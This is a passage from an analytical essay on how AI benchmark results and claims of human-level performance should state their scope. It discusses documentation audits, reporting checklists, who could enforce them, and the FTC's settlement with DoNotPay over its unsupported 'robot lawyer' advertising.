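Barton's article includes several paragraphs on what the results don't mean. Mercor even considered not publishing the results for fear that people would misinterpret them. But many people will see only the headline, so it would help more to put the limits in the claim itself than to add paragraphs to the article. The rewritten headline does this with the words "12", "four" and "simplified".

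A reported score can show some of its scope in the same way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces each published score to the exact test behind it. Someone might report that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The system would show that this score is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, and that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported it. The system also has separate displays for researchers and for policymakers, who may need less technical detail.

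Neither approach guarantees that readers will notice the limits. Researchers could test this by showing people different versions of a headline and asking what they think the AI can do. Such a test would be cheap and would guide wording better than intuition, including the intuition behind the headline proposed above.

### Whether developers fill in the forms

Leaving this information out altogether is currently a more common problem than the one critics of checklists worry about, which is that researchers will tick every box without changing what they do.

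The *HumanVQA* audit found that only one of 49 human baselines came with a time limit. The audit should be fairly reliable, because a language model located the relevant passages and one of the researchers then checked every entry against the original paper.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them. STREAM came out that August, after the reports, so the comparison shows what the companies chose to report without a standard. It would be worth repeating with reports from 2026.

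The largest audit covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format
- the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation
- when a developer and an outside organisation had reported the same result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility details and the developers none

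Software collected most of this information from public databases, so it may have missed details that appear only in a paper's appendix. Many of the fields are also unrelated to scope. Still, developers who don't report their prompts seem unlikely to volunteer a list of discarded runs.

There is less evidence on whether completed forms lead to better research. According to the REFORMS article, reporting standards have improved research in other fields, but a checklist is far from enough. None of the three audits examined whether developers who reported more also ran better tests or wrote more modest headlines.

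A form is harder to fill in carelessly if it requires numbers. A researcher can quickly answer yes to "Did you report all exclusions?", but answering "How many of the 430 passages did you exclude?" requires a count that readers can compare with the number of grades.

Software could also supply some of the answers. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms have seen little use partly because evaluators have to enter the same information several times, so their system extracts it from existing records. A program that runs a benchmark already has a record of how many runs crashed and how many attempts each task received. A person still has to write the target distribution and the widest claim, because the program has no data on which jobs the marketing department will mention.

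### Who could enforce a scope statement

Developers have an incentive to leave out the scope of a comparison. A company that announces a win on four simplified tasks will get less attention than a rival that claims to outperform accountants, even if both have the same data. Some of the pressure to report scope therefore has to come from people who don't profit from the claim.

Journals and conferences can refuse to publish papers that lack the required details. Many medical journals already ask for a CONSORT checklist and flow diagram with every trial. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist, which first asks whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's scope. A "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection, but reviewers can see it. However, many claims of human-level performance first appear on company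 blogs, which journals and conferences don't control.

Benchmark hosts can influence how AI companies report scores, because companies want to appear on their leaderboards. A host could refuse to list a score without a count of exclusions, or print the stricter score beside the usual one. Hosts can also run the tests themselves, as Mercor does for APEX-Accounting, so that every model faces the same conditions. Mercor also sells data to AI companies, however, so running the tests itself does not make it neutral.

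Independent repetition would help too. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Some of those differences probably come from undocumented prompts and settings.

Governments have mostly relied on voluntary guidance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that companies that sign the code have to demonstrate that their model evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test conditions. That requirement is in the code's chapter on safety and security, so it does little to restrain a claim that a model matches human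 accountants.

### The "robot lawyer" case

Advertising law already applies to claims that an AI performs like a professional. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint against the company for deceptive marketing.

The FTC's complaint alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service drafted legal documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and that the company had not hired lawyers to check the quality of those features. The FTC also objected to a claim that the service could find legal violations on a small business's website from only the customer's email address.

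DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, the company also needs adequate evidence before it can claim in its advertising that the service does a lawyer's work as well as a human lawyer.

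In letters to commenters, the FTC (2025) explained that its order against DoNotPay covers claims about any professional service, so the company could not avoid the order by relaunching its product as a robot accountant. The order covers claims about both absolute and relative performance, including comparisons with people. Evidence for these claims must be sufficient in quality and quantity by "standards generally accepted in the relevant fields".

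One commenter asked the FTC to require clear disclaimers about possible errors and an explanation of how the AI works, and another asked for audits before and after release. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on misleading and unsupported claims sufficient. In effect, it restricted the claim itself instead of letting the company keep a broad claim and add a warning. That was probably the better choice because few people read warnings, although audits would have made violations easier to detect.

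The case was easy in that DoNotPay was accused of having no comparison with lawyers, while most of the companies discussed here had real test results. The settlement therefore does not establish whether a good score on a few legal tasks would justify calling a product a "robot lawyer". It also binds only DoNotPay, and it came more than three years after some of the affected customers had subscribed.

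The wording about accepted standards could still matter in a harder case. If evaluators routinely reported coverage and exclusions, a regulator could ask why an advertiser had not done so. A company that advertised an AI accountant based on four simplified tasks would then have to show that experts in the field consider four tasks enough.
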